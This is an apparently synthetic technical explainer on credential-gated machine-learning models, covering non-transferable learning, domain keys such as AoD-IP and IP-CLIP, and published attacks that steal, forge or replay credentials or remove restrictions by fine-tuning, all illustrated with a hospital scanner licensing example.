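# Models that require a credential to predict: domain keys, alerts on mismatched inputs, and how credentials are stolen, forged or replayed

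## What a credential gate does and whom it must stop

A credential gate makes a machine-learning model's valid predictions depend on a secret, called the credential. A user who supplies it gets the model's ordinary answers, while anyone else gets a refusal or answers too poor to be useful. The credential can be a string of characters, a pattern hidden in an image, a list of numbers fed to the model along with its input, or a key that repairs deliberately damaged parts of the model.

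A model makes its predictions by arithmetic. An image classifier, for example, passes a picture's pixel values through layers of multiplications and additions to compute one score per category, and it predicts the category with the highest score. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the correct labels on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Running the finished model on new data is called inference. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also separates a training stage from a deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Credential gates operate in the deployment stage.

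A finished model is a file, and a copy of it works as well as the original. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists what goes into a commercial model: a carefully designed network, a large labelled dataset, a great deal of computing power and scarce expertise. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing. An owner can keep the file and sell only the model's answers, but many customers want the model on their own machines for privacy, for speed or because their network connection is unreliable. *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) names healthcare and finance as industries that require local installation.

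Suppose a hospital licenses an image classifier from a vendor and runs it on a computer in the radiology department, because patient scans may not leave the building. The licence the hospital paid for covers scans from one brand of scanner, the brand on which the vendor tested the model. Scans from another brand show the same organs with different contrast and noise, so they form another domain, a kind of input data with its own source or style. The vendor wants to prevent anyone outside the hospital from using the model, prevent anyone from stealing it, and keep the hospital to the brand it paid for.

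### In front of the model, or inside it

The familiar kind of gate is a server program that checks each request for a character string, such as an API key, and runs the model only if the string is on a list. The model itself is ordinary and would answer anyone. This works as long as the owner controls the server, and most hosted models rely on it. The vendor could install a similar program on the hospital's computer, but a technician could copy the model file to a laptop and run it there without the check. According to the forum post *Preventing AI Misuse*, researchers try to tie the protection to the weights themselves because an interface can't protect the model once the weights leak.

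Such leaks don't require unusual skill. Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AUTHNET*, point to break-ins, disgruntled insiders, and programs that read the decrypted model from a computer's memory.

Their own design is a good example of a gate inside the model. They start with a trained image classifier and pick a layer somewhere in the middle. In that layer they look for neurons (single computing units) that ordinary images barely activate; about 5% of the layer turned out to be enough. Then they compute a secret mask for the input image, which changes the pixels by the rule

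image′ = mask × image + offset,

so that the changed image does activate those quiet neurons. Finally they retrain the later layers on two sets of pictures, one with the mask and one without, until the model classifies the masked pictures well and the unmasked ones badly. No line in the finished program compares a password with a list. The dependence on the secret is spread over the weights, and a thief who looks for a check to delete won't find one.

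Some gates inside the computation lack this property. In *LymphNode*, the program adds a fixed disturbance to the model's intermediate values by default and cancels it if the 32-bit credential hidden in the input is correct. Adding the disturbance is still a separate step, so someone who could edit the program could presumably remove it. Pei and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model runs in a trusted environment, such as signed firmware, and that the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Whether a gate is inside the computation therefore matters less than whether it still works against someone who has the files.

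Watermarking is an older defense against model theft that helps owners prove a model is theirs but doesn't stop others from using it. The owner trains the model to give preset answers to a few odd inputs that only the owner knows. If a vendor suspects that a clinic's classifier is a copy of its own, it can send the classifier those inputs, and getting the preset answers back would give it evidence for a court. But the clinic would have been able to use the model all along. Jiang and colleagues call such methods reactive and gates proactive. *Vision-Language Model IP Protection via Prompt-based Learning* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, between verifying who owns a model and authorizing who may deploy it. Watermarks can also fail to prove ownership, because attackers can retrain a stolen model to remove the mark or make it unclear whose mark it is, as Cai and colleagues note. They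 are still useful alongside a gate, because a watermark might give the owner proof when a thief gets past the gate with a valid credential.

### Four attackers

What a gate can stop depends on what the other side holds.

The outsider with query access can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. In the hospital this might be a visitor who has found the classifier's address on the internal network. This attacker is weak, but less so when the model runs on a local machine. A company that hosts a model can limit how many requests it accepts from one customer, but Pei and colleagues stress that an attacker can query a local model as fast as the hardware allows and for as long as they like. They also assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and the general design of the gate, which is prudent because designs appear in published papers.

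An eavesdropper uses a compromised workstation or a network tap to record valid requests on their way to the model. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms treats networks as open to eavesdropping at any point between the two parties unless stated otherwise. This attacker doesn't have to understand how the gate works, because replaying a recorded request may be enough to get through it.

Someone with white-box access has the model's weights and code, as the technician with the laptop does. NIST uses the term more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data. Someone with the weights and code can inspect every intermediate value, run the model unobserved as often as they like, and retrain it on any labelled scans they have. Cai and colleagues design against this attacker because they see a gate inside the model as the last defence after everything around it has failed.

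Licensed users can also misuse a genuine credential that they obtained honestly. A radiologist might share it with a friend's clinic, or a hospital might buy a second brand of scanner and run the model on those scans too. A gate that checks only whether the credential is valid will allow both. Issuing each user a separate credential lets the owner trace a shared credential to its source, and Jiang and colleagues list traceability among the properties that owners should want. To block scans from the second scanner, the gate must also check the input data. Domain keys are designed for this. In *Authorize-on-Demand* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a credential works for only one kind of input, and the model also reports whether the input is authorized.

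One person can fill several of these roles. The hospital is a difficult case because it already holds both the files and the credential. The vendor can then enforce only the limit on scanner brands, and must do so on a machine the hospital controls. The vendor also may not know how many people hold the credential. In the arrangement that Pei and colleagues describe, the owner issues keys to the organisation that operates the model, and that organisation distributes them to its end-users itself.

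### Extraction, forging and replay

Credential extraction means obtaining the genuine credential, whether from a user, a device, recorded traffic or the model itself. For example, a technician could open a settings file on the hospital's radiology workstation and copy the secret mask that the software applies to every scan. The technician could then send requests that look exactly like the hospital's.

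Credential forging means constructing a different credential that the gate also accepts. Suppose the clinic across town has a copy of the model files but not the mask. It starts with a random mask, measures how well the model does on a few dozen scans with known diagnoses, changes the mask slightly in the direction that improves the result, and repeats until it has a mask that works, whether or not it matches the vendor's. Cai and colleagues report that their gate resisted their attempts to reverse-engineer it, and they argue that it tolerates only very small deviations from the true key, which would make a working forgery hard to find.

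The crudest way to forge a credential is to guess it. In *LymphNode*, a random image has about a one in 4.3 billion (1 in 2³²) chance of carrying the right 32 bits. That is ample protection against accidental matches, but less protection than it seems against deliberate guessing. Pei and colleagues measured a protected model at 5,875 images a second on a laptop graphics card, and at that speed 4.3 billion tries take about eight and a half days. A match would open the gate for that one image only, and the attacker would still have to notice it.

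Replay means resending a recorded valid credential or request. For example, a contractor who has tapped the hospital network records a morning's traffic and resends one of the messages that evening, and the classifier answers. The contractor may never have seen the credential, since a captured message can work even if its contents are unreadable. Repeating an old request only returns an old diagnosis, but replay becomes useful when the contractor can separate the credential from its original scan and attach it to a new one.

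The standard defense against replay, which predates machine learning, is what NIST calls a challenge-response protocol. The verifier sends a fresh value each time, and the user combines it with the secret and returns the result, so a recorded response won't work later. A static credential, one that stays the same from request to request, lacks this protection. A learned vector or a fixed mask is static unless the designer adds something that changes with each request.

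The difference between the three attacks matters most when the vendor tries to repair the damage. If someone has extracted a credential, the vendor can withdraw it and issue another. A forged credential may still work after that, because it depends only on how the gate behaves, so the vendor may have to retrain the gate. Against replay, a new credential doesn't help for long if the eavesdropper is still listening.

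Stealing a credential is also different from model extraction, in which the attacker sends the model thousands of inputs, stores the outputs, and trains a substitute model on the pairs. Pei and colleagues ran this attack against a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 92.54% accuracy. Without any defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 42.88% accuracy, and 50,000 queries produced one with 85.24%. With the gate closed, the copies' accuracy stayed between 13.71% and 15.28% regardless of the number of queries, compared with 10% for random guessing.

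This is a strong result against outsiders, but the test covered only an attacker without a credential. A licensed user, or a thief with a stolen credential, gets clean answers, so the 85% figure for the undefended model is probably a better guide for them. The substitute model they end up with requires no credential.

### How researchers measure a gate

Nearly every paper in this field reports accuracy with the credential and accuracy without it. Accuracy with the credential should stay close to that of the original model, and accuracy without it should fall to the level of guessing. Across six types of network, Cai and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.18% for legitimate users and an average accuracy of 22.03% for everyone else. Accuracy without the credential can depend heavily on the gate's settings. In one test in *LymphNode*, the gate disturbed some of the channels in a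 layer (the parallel maps of features that the layer computes). Accuracy with the credential was 94.5% throughout. Without it, accuracy was still 88.6% when the gate disturbed a fifth of the channels, which gives almost no protection, and 13.6% when it disturbed three fifths.

The accuracy of guessing also depends on the task. With ten equally common categories, it is 10%. If the hospital's classifier only sorts scans into healthy and diseased, and nine in ten are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate. A two-way classifier that is wrong 95% of the time offers no protection, since anyone who notices can reverse its answers.

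Low accuracy has a further drawback when the unauthorized user is careless rather than malicious. If a nurse feeds in a scan from the wrong brand of scanner and the model responds with silent degradation, meaning wrong predictions and no warning, somebody may act on the diagnosis. Some newer gates therefore give an alert, an explicit output that marks the request as unauthorized. The false-alert rate is the share of authorized requests that set off the alert, and the missed-alert rate is the share of unauthorized requests that don't. If the hospital submits 1,000 scans under its licence and the model flags 20, the false-alert rate is 2%. If 200 scans from the other brand go in and 10 raise no alert, the missed-alert rate is 5%. A designer can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise, so neither is very informative alone.

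None of these measures covers a stolen credential. Accuracy "without the credential" describes results for people who supply no credential or a wrong one, but a thief with the real secret gets the same accuracy as an authorized user. Designers mostly handle theft by assuming that the credential is protected. Cai and colleagues assume that the secret stays completely isolated from the attacker and leave it to others to work out how to isolate it. Pei and colleagues have the owner deliver keys over a secure separate channel. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), which describes a key that unlocks a model's weights, assumes that the key is stored securely and excludes attackers who exploit knowledge of how the owner selected it.

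## Restricting a model to one kind of data: non-transferable learning and its first keys

Developers can hold a licensed user, such as the hospital, to one kind of data by building the limit into the model's training. In *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues set out to train a model that works on one domain and fails on the rest, no matter who runs it. In one of their examples, a company trains a recommendation system on adults' data and doesn't want it to work for teenagers.

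Restricting a model to one kind of data goes against the usual aim of research on domains, which is to make a model's skill carry over to new data. Some skill carries over even without training designed for that purpose. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary classifier trained on plain handwritten digits still correctly classified 57.4% of digits on busy backgrounds.

### Training a model to fail

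The source domain is the data the model should keep working on, and the target domain is the data it should fail on. For the hospital's vendor, scans from the licensed brand are the source and scans from the other brand are the target. Wang and colleagues divide the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation, and a classifier, which turns the representation into a category.

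The quantity that training makes as small as possible is called the loss. Normally it is just the model's error, so the simplest way to make a model fail on the target is to subtract its target error from its source error. But that might change only the classifier. If the feature extractor still represented both domains alike, an attacker with a few labelled target images could retrain the classifier and undo the restriction. So the full loss also rewards the model for pulling the two sets of representations apart:

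loss = source error − min(β, α × target error × distance)

distance = min(β′, α′ × MMD)

The scaling factors α and α′ are both 0.1 in the experiments. The upper limits β and β′ are both 1 and keep the second term from overwhelming the first. Because the loss multiplies the target error by the distance, target errors do not lower the loss while the two sets of representations coincide.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two groups of representations are. It starts from a similarity score for any two representations u and v:

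k(u, v) = e^(−‖u − v‖²)

Here ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them. Identical representations score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. If s and s′ are representations of source images, and t and t′ of target images, then

MMD = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t).

The MMD is 0 when the feature extractor represents both domains the same way, because the three averages are then equal. It approaches 2 when each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other.

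Wang and colleagues offer a source-only version for cases when a vendor can't collect examples of everything it wants to block. A second network learns to generate images like the source images, then shifts them away from the source by set amounts in several directions, while keeping each one recognisable as its category. These artificial images replace the target domain in the loss.

The best-known results use five digit datasets. A classifier trained normally on MNIST-M, which puts handwritten digits on varied backgrounds, correctly classifies 97.0% of the plain digits in MNIST. Source-only training reduced that to 14.7% (guessing gives about 10%). Accuracy on MNIST-M itself fell only from 91.3% to 89.1%. When the training used MNIST as a known target, accuracy on MNIST fell further, to 11.7%.

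The source-only version did worse on some other pairs. A model trained on synthetic digits still classified 39.2% of MNIST correctly, down from 60.4%. A vendor would discover this only by testing on the target data, but the source-only version is meant for vendors who don't have that data.

### The authorized patch

So far, users don't have to supply a secret. Wang and colleagues add one by attaching a patch, a faint fixed pattern of pixels, to the source images. They train the model to work only on source images that carry the patch. They treat source images without the patch as blocked data, along with all the artificial neighbouring images, patched or not.

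A model trained on patched MNIST digits correctly classified 98.5% of them, but only 11.6% of the same digits without the patch. Its accuracy was also low on patched images from the other four collections, between 7.7% and 17.7%. The model therefore works only when the input is the right kind of data and carries the patch. Wang and colleagues present the limit on data as protection against leaked keys, since a thief with the patch could use the model only on the source domain.

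That protection is incomplete. For the model that learned from MNIST-M, adding the patch to plain MNIST digits raised accuracy from 9.5% to 42.7%. Wang and colleagues argue that 42.7% is still too poor to attract users, which is probably true for reading digits, but the patch clearly gave partial access to the neighbouring domain. They also left the question of forging the patch to future work. The patch is a static credential included in every authorized image, so someone who obtained the same image with and without it could presumably work out the pattern by subtraction.

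### Two keys to a blocked domain

The patch gives access to the source domain. Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, designed a key that instead restores access to the domain that training has blocked. They imagine an application where regular users may query the model on some of the data and members may query it on all of the data. Plain non-transferable learning would require a separate model for each group, but with a key one model can serve both.

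Zeng and Lu's task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from five genres, including telephone conversations, government documents and fiction, and each genre was treated as a domain. They used BERT, a widely used language model, as the feature extractor. They kept the MMD term but removed the need for labelled target text, which can be expensive to get, by replacing the target error with a small classifier that predicts a text's domain from its representation. Training BERT and the classifier together tends to make BERT represent the genres in clearly different ways.

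Without any key, this reduced accuracy on the blocked genres to between 32.6% and 40.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The largest drop was from 80.4% to 34.6%, for a model trained on travel writing and tested on government documents.

The first kind of key is a secret sentence that the user puts in front of the input. Zeng and Lu chose a deliberately ungrammatical one, "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." During training they treat target text with this sentence in front as a third domain. The loss pulls its representations towards those of the source domain and pushes those of plain target text away:

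key loss = α × MMD(target with key, source) − min(c, MMD(source, target))

In this formula, α is again a scaling factor and c is an upper limit. The domain classifier also learns to put target text that contains the key in the same group as the source text.

The second kind of key is an adapter, a small trained network placed just after the layer where BERT turns words into numbers. It compresses those numbers, expands them again and adds the result to the originals. This shifts target text towards the form of source text, while an extra term in the loss keeps enough information in the shifted text for the task. The adapter has about 99,000 parameters, or 0.09% of BERT's 109 million, so a member could receive it as a small file.

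Averaged over all twenty pairs of genres, the secret sentence raised accuracy on blocked text from 36.0% to 69.7%. The adapter raised it from 36.1% to 74.4%, almost as high as the 75.0% that an unrestricted model averages on the same pairs. When members attached the secret sentence to source text, which needs no key, average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.3%, but the adapter caused no such drop.

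Zeng and Lu also removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. Without the MMD term, the secret sentence stopped working, and accuracy on blocked text was 41.6% without the sentence and 40.8% with it. For the adapter, the domain classifier mattered more. Without the classifier, the model scored 64.4% on blocked text with no key, so it was hardly restricted.

Both kinds of key are early domain keys, because they make a model's answers on one domain depend on a secret. They are limited, though, because the source domain stays open to everybody and each model has a single key for every member and every request. Zeng and Lu mention several keys for several levels of access only as future work. Their main results compare the right key with no key, so they don't show how closely a forged sentence would have to match the key to work.

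The model also doesn't give an alert. It tends to assign one fixed label to everything from the blocked domain. Zeng and Lu warn that this can look like accurate prediction, because the locked model would score very well if nearly all the blocked texts happened to belong to that category.

### IP-CLIP and its domain tokens

Non-transferable learning usually retrains the whole network, which takes a lot of compute for large models. IP-CLIP, the design in *Vision-Language Model IP Protection via Prompt-based Learning*, avoids this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its representation with those of several text prompts, one for each category, and picking the closest. IP-CLIP leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that generates the prompts.

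The add-on takes values from several layers of CLIP's visual network as it processes an image. It computes a domain token from their mean and spread at each layer, which capture style more than content. The domain token is a learned vector that marks whether the image comes from the authorized or the unauthorized domain. The add-on also computes image tokens that describe what the picture shows. The prompt consists of the domain token, the image tokens and a slot for the category. The system is trained to match images from the authorized domain with the correct category and to give wrong answers for images from the unauthorized domain. Stored features from both domains add variety in style during training.

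IP-CLIP's add-on derives the domain token from the picture, so the user supplies no credential. The vendor has to choose the authorized and unauthorized domains before training. If the hospital later paid for a second brand of scanner, the vendor would have to train the add-on again. *Authorize-on-Demand* allows the choice of domains to be changed after training, through keys that the user supplies.

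Keeping CLIP's weights unchanged also has a security drawback. A thief with white-box access could presumably discard the add-on and use the original CLIP, losing only what the add-on had learned about the task.

### Removing the restriction by fine-tuning

An attacker can't discard a module when the restriction is spread through the weights, but can try to remove the restriction by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the finished model on a modest amount of new data. Wang and colleagues trained models to fail on images with a trigger patch, then tried six watermark-removal methods on them, several based on fine-tuning. Accuracy on images with the patch stayed between 9.1% and 16.3%.

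A more specialised attack, described in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024), did far better. The paper first examined how restricted models behave on data that belongs to neither the source nor the target. When even a little random noise was added to source images, the models became overconfident and tended to give them the same fixed label that they gave target images. Hong and colleagues explain that good performance on the source depends on very precise weights, while failure on the target survives larger changes to them, so the failing behaviour spreads to slightly unusual inputs. Honest customers might therefore get a confident wrong diagnosis from a slightly noisy scan, even if it came from the licensed brand.

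The TransNTL attack exploits the similarity between noisy source images and images from the blocked target domain. The attacker needs the model's weights and a small share of the source data, but no target data. The attacker distorts the source images in various ways, then fine-tunes the model until its predictions on the distorted images match its predictions on the clean ones. The attack also steers the model away from solutions that depend on very precise weights. As accuracy recovers on the distorted source images, it also recovers on the target domain. With 10% of the source data, accuracy on the target domain rose by up to about 72 percentage points.

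The hospital in the running example has everything this attack requires. It holds the model's files, and it produces more licensed scans every day.

Hong and colleagues propose a defence that uses their attack during the original training. The vendor adds a loss term that makes the model treat clean and distorted source images consistently, which removes the weakness in advance. They report that the defence works against TransNTL.

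An attacker with labelled target data can more directly fine-tune the model on that data. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) defends against this with training that alternates between two kinds of step. The first simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on restricted data, measures how well each resulting version performs, and changes the original weights so that those versions perform badly. The second trains the model on its proper task to keep it useful. Deng and colleagues report that fine-tuning a protected model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch, or more, across three fine-tuning methods and five training algorithms.

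*Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) instead removes selected connections from the network. It reports better resistance than earlier methods, whether the attacker retrains every layer or only the last. It acknowledges that preventing all leakage to the target domain remains difficult because similar datasets have so much in common.

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, compared five protection methods under the same attacks. They tested the original method, SOPHON, CUTI-domain and the related CUPI-domain, and H-NTL. CUTI-domain also trains on images that mix source style with target content, and H-NTL separates what an image shows from its style. The test used two photograph collections, CIFAR10 and STL10, one as the source and the other as the blocked target. An unprotected model reached 65.7% accuracy on the target. The attacker had 10% as much data as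 the training set. The table gives accuracy on the target in percent, and the last two columns show results for the most successful of several attacks.

| Protection | Before attack | TransNTL (source data) | Fine-tuning on labelled target data | Adaptation to unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
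| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 43.6 |

For four of the five methods, TransNTL brought accuracy to within about six points of the unprotected model. Ordinary fine-tuning on source data left the original method's accuracy at 10% or below, which helps explain why the early tests looked reassuring. The last column contradicts Wang and colleagues' prediction that techniques for adapting a model to unlabelled target data would fail against their training. Hong and Liu wrote both TransNTL and the comparison, so an independent test of the attack would be useful.

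Deng and colleagues consider a defence successful if the attacker gains nothing over training a new model on the same data. SOPHON's 72.9% accuracy after the attack doesn't show whether it met that standard, although the figure looks like a clear failure for a method designed to resist this kind of fine-tuning. The protection also reduced accuracy on the source domain to 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for the unprotected model.

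### Disguising the input

Keeping the weights secret would stop all of these fine-tuning attacks, but the restriction can fail even then. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) changes the input images instead of the model. The attacker has query access, 1% of the authorized data and some unlabelled images from the blocked domain. The attacker trains one network to redraw blocked images in the style of authorized ones, and a second to distinguish the redrawn images from real authorized images. A third network is trained to recover the original from each redrawn image, which makes the first less likely to erase the object in the picture. The attacker also adjusts the redrawing until the model is about as confident on redrawn images as on authorized ones and spreads its answers over the categories in a similar way.

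With CIFAR10 authorized and STL10 blocked, disguising the images raised accuracy on the blocked images from 9.8% to 61.4% for a model protected by the original method. TransNTL reached 27.2% with the same 1% of authorized data and full access to the weights. Across six combinations of datasets and protection methods, disguising the images did better in four and TransNTL did better in two. Both attacks were much weaker on VisDA, whose two domains differ more. There, disguised images reached only 21.7% against the original method.

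Hiding the model's confidence scores from users would help only a little. Xiang and colleagues also trained the redrawing network without using the protected model, and still reached 59.6% accuracy on the blocked STL10 images.

Like Zeng and Lu's adapter, the redrawing network makes blocked inputs resemble authorized ones. In effect, the attacker has forged an adapter key for a model whose owner never issued one. Xiang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on text, where small changes in wording can change the correct answer.

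## Domain keys for a vision-language model: Authorize-on-Demand

AoD-IP, the design in *Authorize-on-Demand*, lets a vendor open a model to a new domain by sending the customer a key instead of training the model again. It comes from the same group as IP-CLIP. (Its first author, Lianyu Wang, is not the Wang who led the work on non-transferable learning.)

The key is a credential token, a list of numbers that the model takes as input along with the image. Each token should work for only one domain.

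### From image to answer

CLIP, the model underneath AoD-IP, consists of two networks, a visual encoder for pictures and a text encoder for prompts such as "a photo of a chair". OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and their captions, so that a picture's representation ends up close to that of a text describing it. CLIP converts the similarities between a picture and the prompts into probabilities:

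probability of category c = e^(s(c)/τ) / [e^(s(1)/τ) + … + e^(s(N)/τ)]

Here s(c) is the similarity between the picture and the prompt for category c, and N is the number of categories. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how far the best match stands out from the rest.

Wang and colleagues freeze both encoders, so training never changes their weights. They train three projectors, which are small networks that output tokens. A token here is a vector that the text encoder can process as if it were a word.

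Suppose a user holds the key for artworks and submits a painting of a chair. The visual encoder computes the painting's representation. The image projector uses this representation to produce an image token for what the picture shows, and the domain projector uses it to produce a domain token for what kind of picture it is, much as in IP-CLIP. The user supplies the credential token. The program puts all three tokens into the prompt for each category, and the text encoder turns each prompt into a representation. The model then compares the painting's representation with those of the prompts, and the one for "chair" should be the closest.

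The domain token comes from the picture and the credential token comes from the user. The text encoder receives both in the same prompt, so its output can depend on whether they match, without any step that compares the credential with a stored copy. Training uses this by adding an extra category, "unauthorized", which the model should predict when the tokens don't match.

A thief with the files could still discard the projectors and keep plain CLIP, as with IP-CLIP. Since CLIP is public, the vendor is protecting only what its own training added. It is hard to tell how much that is, because the unprotected model in the experiments is a CLIP that Wang and colleagues had trained on labelled images, and their tables give no accuracy for CLIP without such training.

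### Issuing a key for a new domain

The third projector, which the paper calls the encryption projector, produces the credential tokens. The vendor keeps it and releases everything else. Despite its name, it is a trained network like the other two, not a cipher. A cipher's designers can usually estimate how much computation is needed to break it, but no such estimate exists for a projector.

When the hospital buys its second scanner, it asks the vendor for another key. The vendor uses the encryption projector to generate a token for the new brand and sends it to the hospital. The hospital's software then attaches the first token to scans from the first machine and the second token to scans from the second. The model files on the hospital's computer don't change.

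For this to work, the model has to cope with domains that the vendor didn't have at training time. Wang and colleagues prepare it with "extended data", which they make by changing the style of the images they do have. In the supplement, they list fourteen operations for the setting in which the vendor has no examples of the data it wants to block. Several change the contrast, brightness, colour or sharpness. Others rotate, slant or shift the picture, and one leaves it unchanged. These changes are mild compared with the difference between a photograph and a sketch, so the model's performance on real new domains matters a good deal.

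The paper illustrates the intended behaviour with six cases, A to F. In case A, the image comes from the domain that the vendor authorized during training, and the credential matches it. The model gives its prediction and reports that the input is authorized. The model also works in cases B and C, which use two domains that the vendor added later, each with its own new credential. For the hospital, these would be scans from the second scanner with the second key, and perhaps a third pair after that. In cases D, E and F, the credential and the image don't match, as when a scan from the second machine arrives with the first machine's key. The model then gives a wrong prediction and flags the input as unauthorized.

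It is unclear from the text whether a credential token is fixed for a whole domain or changes with every image. Wang and colleagues write that each input consists of a data sample and "its credential token", which could mean one token per image. But they also compare credentials to keys that unlock domains, and on their conference poster they describe the token as bound to the authorized domain.

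A fixed token is more practical because only the vendor has the encryption projector. If every image needed a new token, the hospital would have to send the vendor each scan, or something computed from it, and wait for a reply, which would defeat the purpose of installing the model locally. The hospital can avoid this by reusing a token that the vendor issues once, but that token is then a static credential.

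### The training loss

The printed loss has five terms. Each of the first four uses cross-entropy, written CE below, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular category. It is 0 when the model is certain of that category and grows as the probability falls. In slightly simplified notation:

loss = 0.1 × CE(authorized image, correct category)
 − 0.1 × CE(authorized image, "unauthorized")
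 + CE(unauthorized image, "unauthorized")
 + CE(extended image, "unauthorized")
 − KL(authorized text features, extended text features)

The first term trains the model to classify authorized images correctly. The second has a minus sign, so training increases that cross-entropy, which lowers the probability the model gives to "unauthorized" when the image is authorized. The third and fourth do the reverse for unauthorized and extended images.

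KL in the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

KL(P, Q) = sum over i of P(i) × ln[P(i)/Q(i)]

It is 0 when the two are identical. Text features are ordinary lists of numbers, so the program has to rescale them into positive numbers that add up to 1 before applying the formula. The minus sign again makes training increase the quantity, which pushes apart the text encoder's outputs for authorized and extended data.

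All these signs agree with the purposes Wang and colleagues give for the terms. But both subtracted quantities in the printed formula can grow without bound, so in principle training could keep lowering the loss by enlarging them while neglecting the other terms. The original non-transferable learning loss capped its subtracted term for this reason. A working implementation of AoD-IP presumably limits both quantities somehow.

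The first weight looks like a mistake. The paper uses a constant λ₁, set to 0.1, in the second term, and it also appears in the definition of the first. If the model spreads its probability over the ordinary categories plus "unauthorized", as the notation suggests, the first two terms then combine into

0.1 × ln[probability of "unauthorized" / probability of the correct category].

The other wrong categories no longer appear in the sum of the two terms. If the model gives a picture of a chair 70% for "chair", 10% for "unauthorized" and 20% for everything else, the two terms add up to 0.1 × ln(1/7), or about −0.19. If it gives another chair 35% for "chair", 5% for "unauthorized" and 60% for "table", the sum is the same because the ratio of "unauthorized" to "chair" is the same, even though the model classifies the second chair as a table.

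Without the extra 0.1 in the first term, the two pictures would contribute about 0.13 and 0.75, and training would correct the second. The factor may therefore be a misprint that isn't in the code. The good accuracy in the experiments doesn't show whether the code includes the factor, since frozen CLIP features already separate chairs from tables fairly well.

The loss also has no term that rewards a correct answer for an extended image that arrives with its own key. Extended images appear in training only as inputs to reject, presumably because they come with the original domain's credential. The model's ability to accept keys for new domains must then be a by-product of learning which credentials and images belong together, and the loss does not guarantee it.

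The supplement contains one ablation, a test that changes part of a method to see how much it matters. On one task from Mini-DomainNet, with clip art authorized and paintings unauthorized, Wang and colleagues varied λ₁ from 0.01 to 1. Accuracy on paintings stayed between 11.8% and 13.0%. Accuracy on clip art stayed between 82.8% and 84.1%, except at λ₁ = 1, where the table lists 93.6%. That would be about 8 points better than the unprotected model, so it is probably a misprint for 83.6%. Removing the credential token, the extended data or the KL term and training again would have been more useful.

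### Accuracy after switching keys

Wang and colleagues tested AoD-IP on three image datasets, each showing the same kinds of object in different styles. Office-31 has more than 4,000 images of 31 kinds of object, from Amazon product pages, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Office-Home-65 has over 15,000 images in 65 categories, divided into art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Mini-DomainNet has more than 140,000 images of 126 kinds of object, divided into clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches.

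In each task, one domain was authorized, a second was unauthorized, and the others were held back as new domains to switch to after training. There were 6 tasks on Office-31 and 12 on each of the other two datasets. In one Office-Home-65 task, art was authorized and clip art was unauthorized. The model classified 84.8% of the art correctly and 2.8% of the clip art. After the authorized domain was switched to product pictures, it classified 92.3% of those correctly and 5.0% of the clip art. After a switch to real-world photographs, it classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly and 6.3% of the clip art.

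The next table gives averages over all tasks, in percent, calculated from the domain-by-domain results. The authorized columns include domains that the model switched to after training.

| Collection | Authorized, unprotected model | Authorized, AoD-IP | Unauthorized, unprotected model | Unauthorized, AoD-IP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Office-Home-65 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
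| Mini-DomainNet | 84.5 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 13.4 | 0.8 |

Accuracy can fall below that of random guessing because "unauthorized" is never the correct name of an object. A model that gives this answer to every blocked image scores zero on those images.

For some pairs of domains, accuracy on the unauthorized domain was much higher than the averages suggest. With real-world photographs authorized and art unauthorized, the model still classified 24.3% of the art correctly. In Mini-DomainNet, with paintings authorized and photographs unauthorized, it classified 23.1% of the photographs correctly. Two scanner brands may well be more alike than paintings and photographs, so the vendor in the hospital example shouldn't count on the lower averages.

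The averages also hide differences between keys. On Office-31, AoD-IP's average for webcam pictures equals the unprotected model's 94.4%, but the individual results range from 92.6% to 97.5%. The reported loss of 0.13 points on authorized data in Office-Home-65 is also an average, in which gains in some tasks offset losses in others.

After switching, AoD-IP is, surprisingly, as accurate as an unprotected model trained on the new domain. When Wang and colleagues trained it with art as the authorized domain and then switched it to clip art, it classified 75.3% of clip art correctly in one task and 77.0% in another. An unprotected model scored 68.0% on clip art when trained on art and 75.0% when trained on clip art itself. Product pictures and real-world photographs show the same pattern.

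A key should unlock what a model can already do, so it is odd that these keys seem to add ability. AoD-IP's prompts may carry over to new domains better than the baseline's training does. Or labelled images from the new domains may have been used in training or in making the keys, in which case adding a domain would take more than sending a vector. Wang and colleagues say the switch needs no retraining, but they are referring to the backbone, which is frozen anyway.

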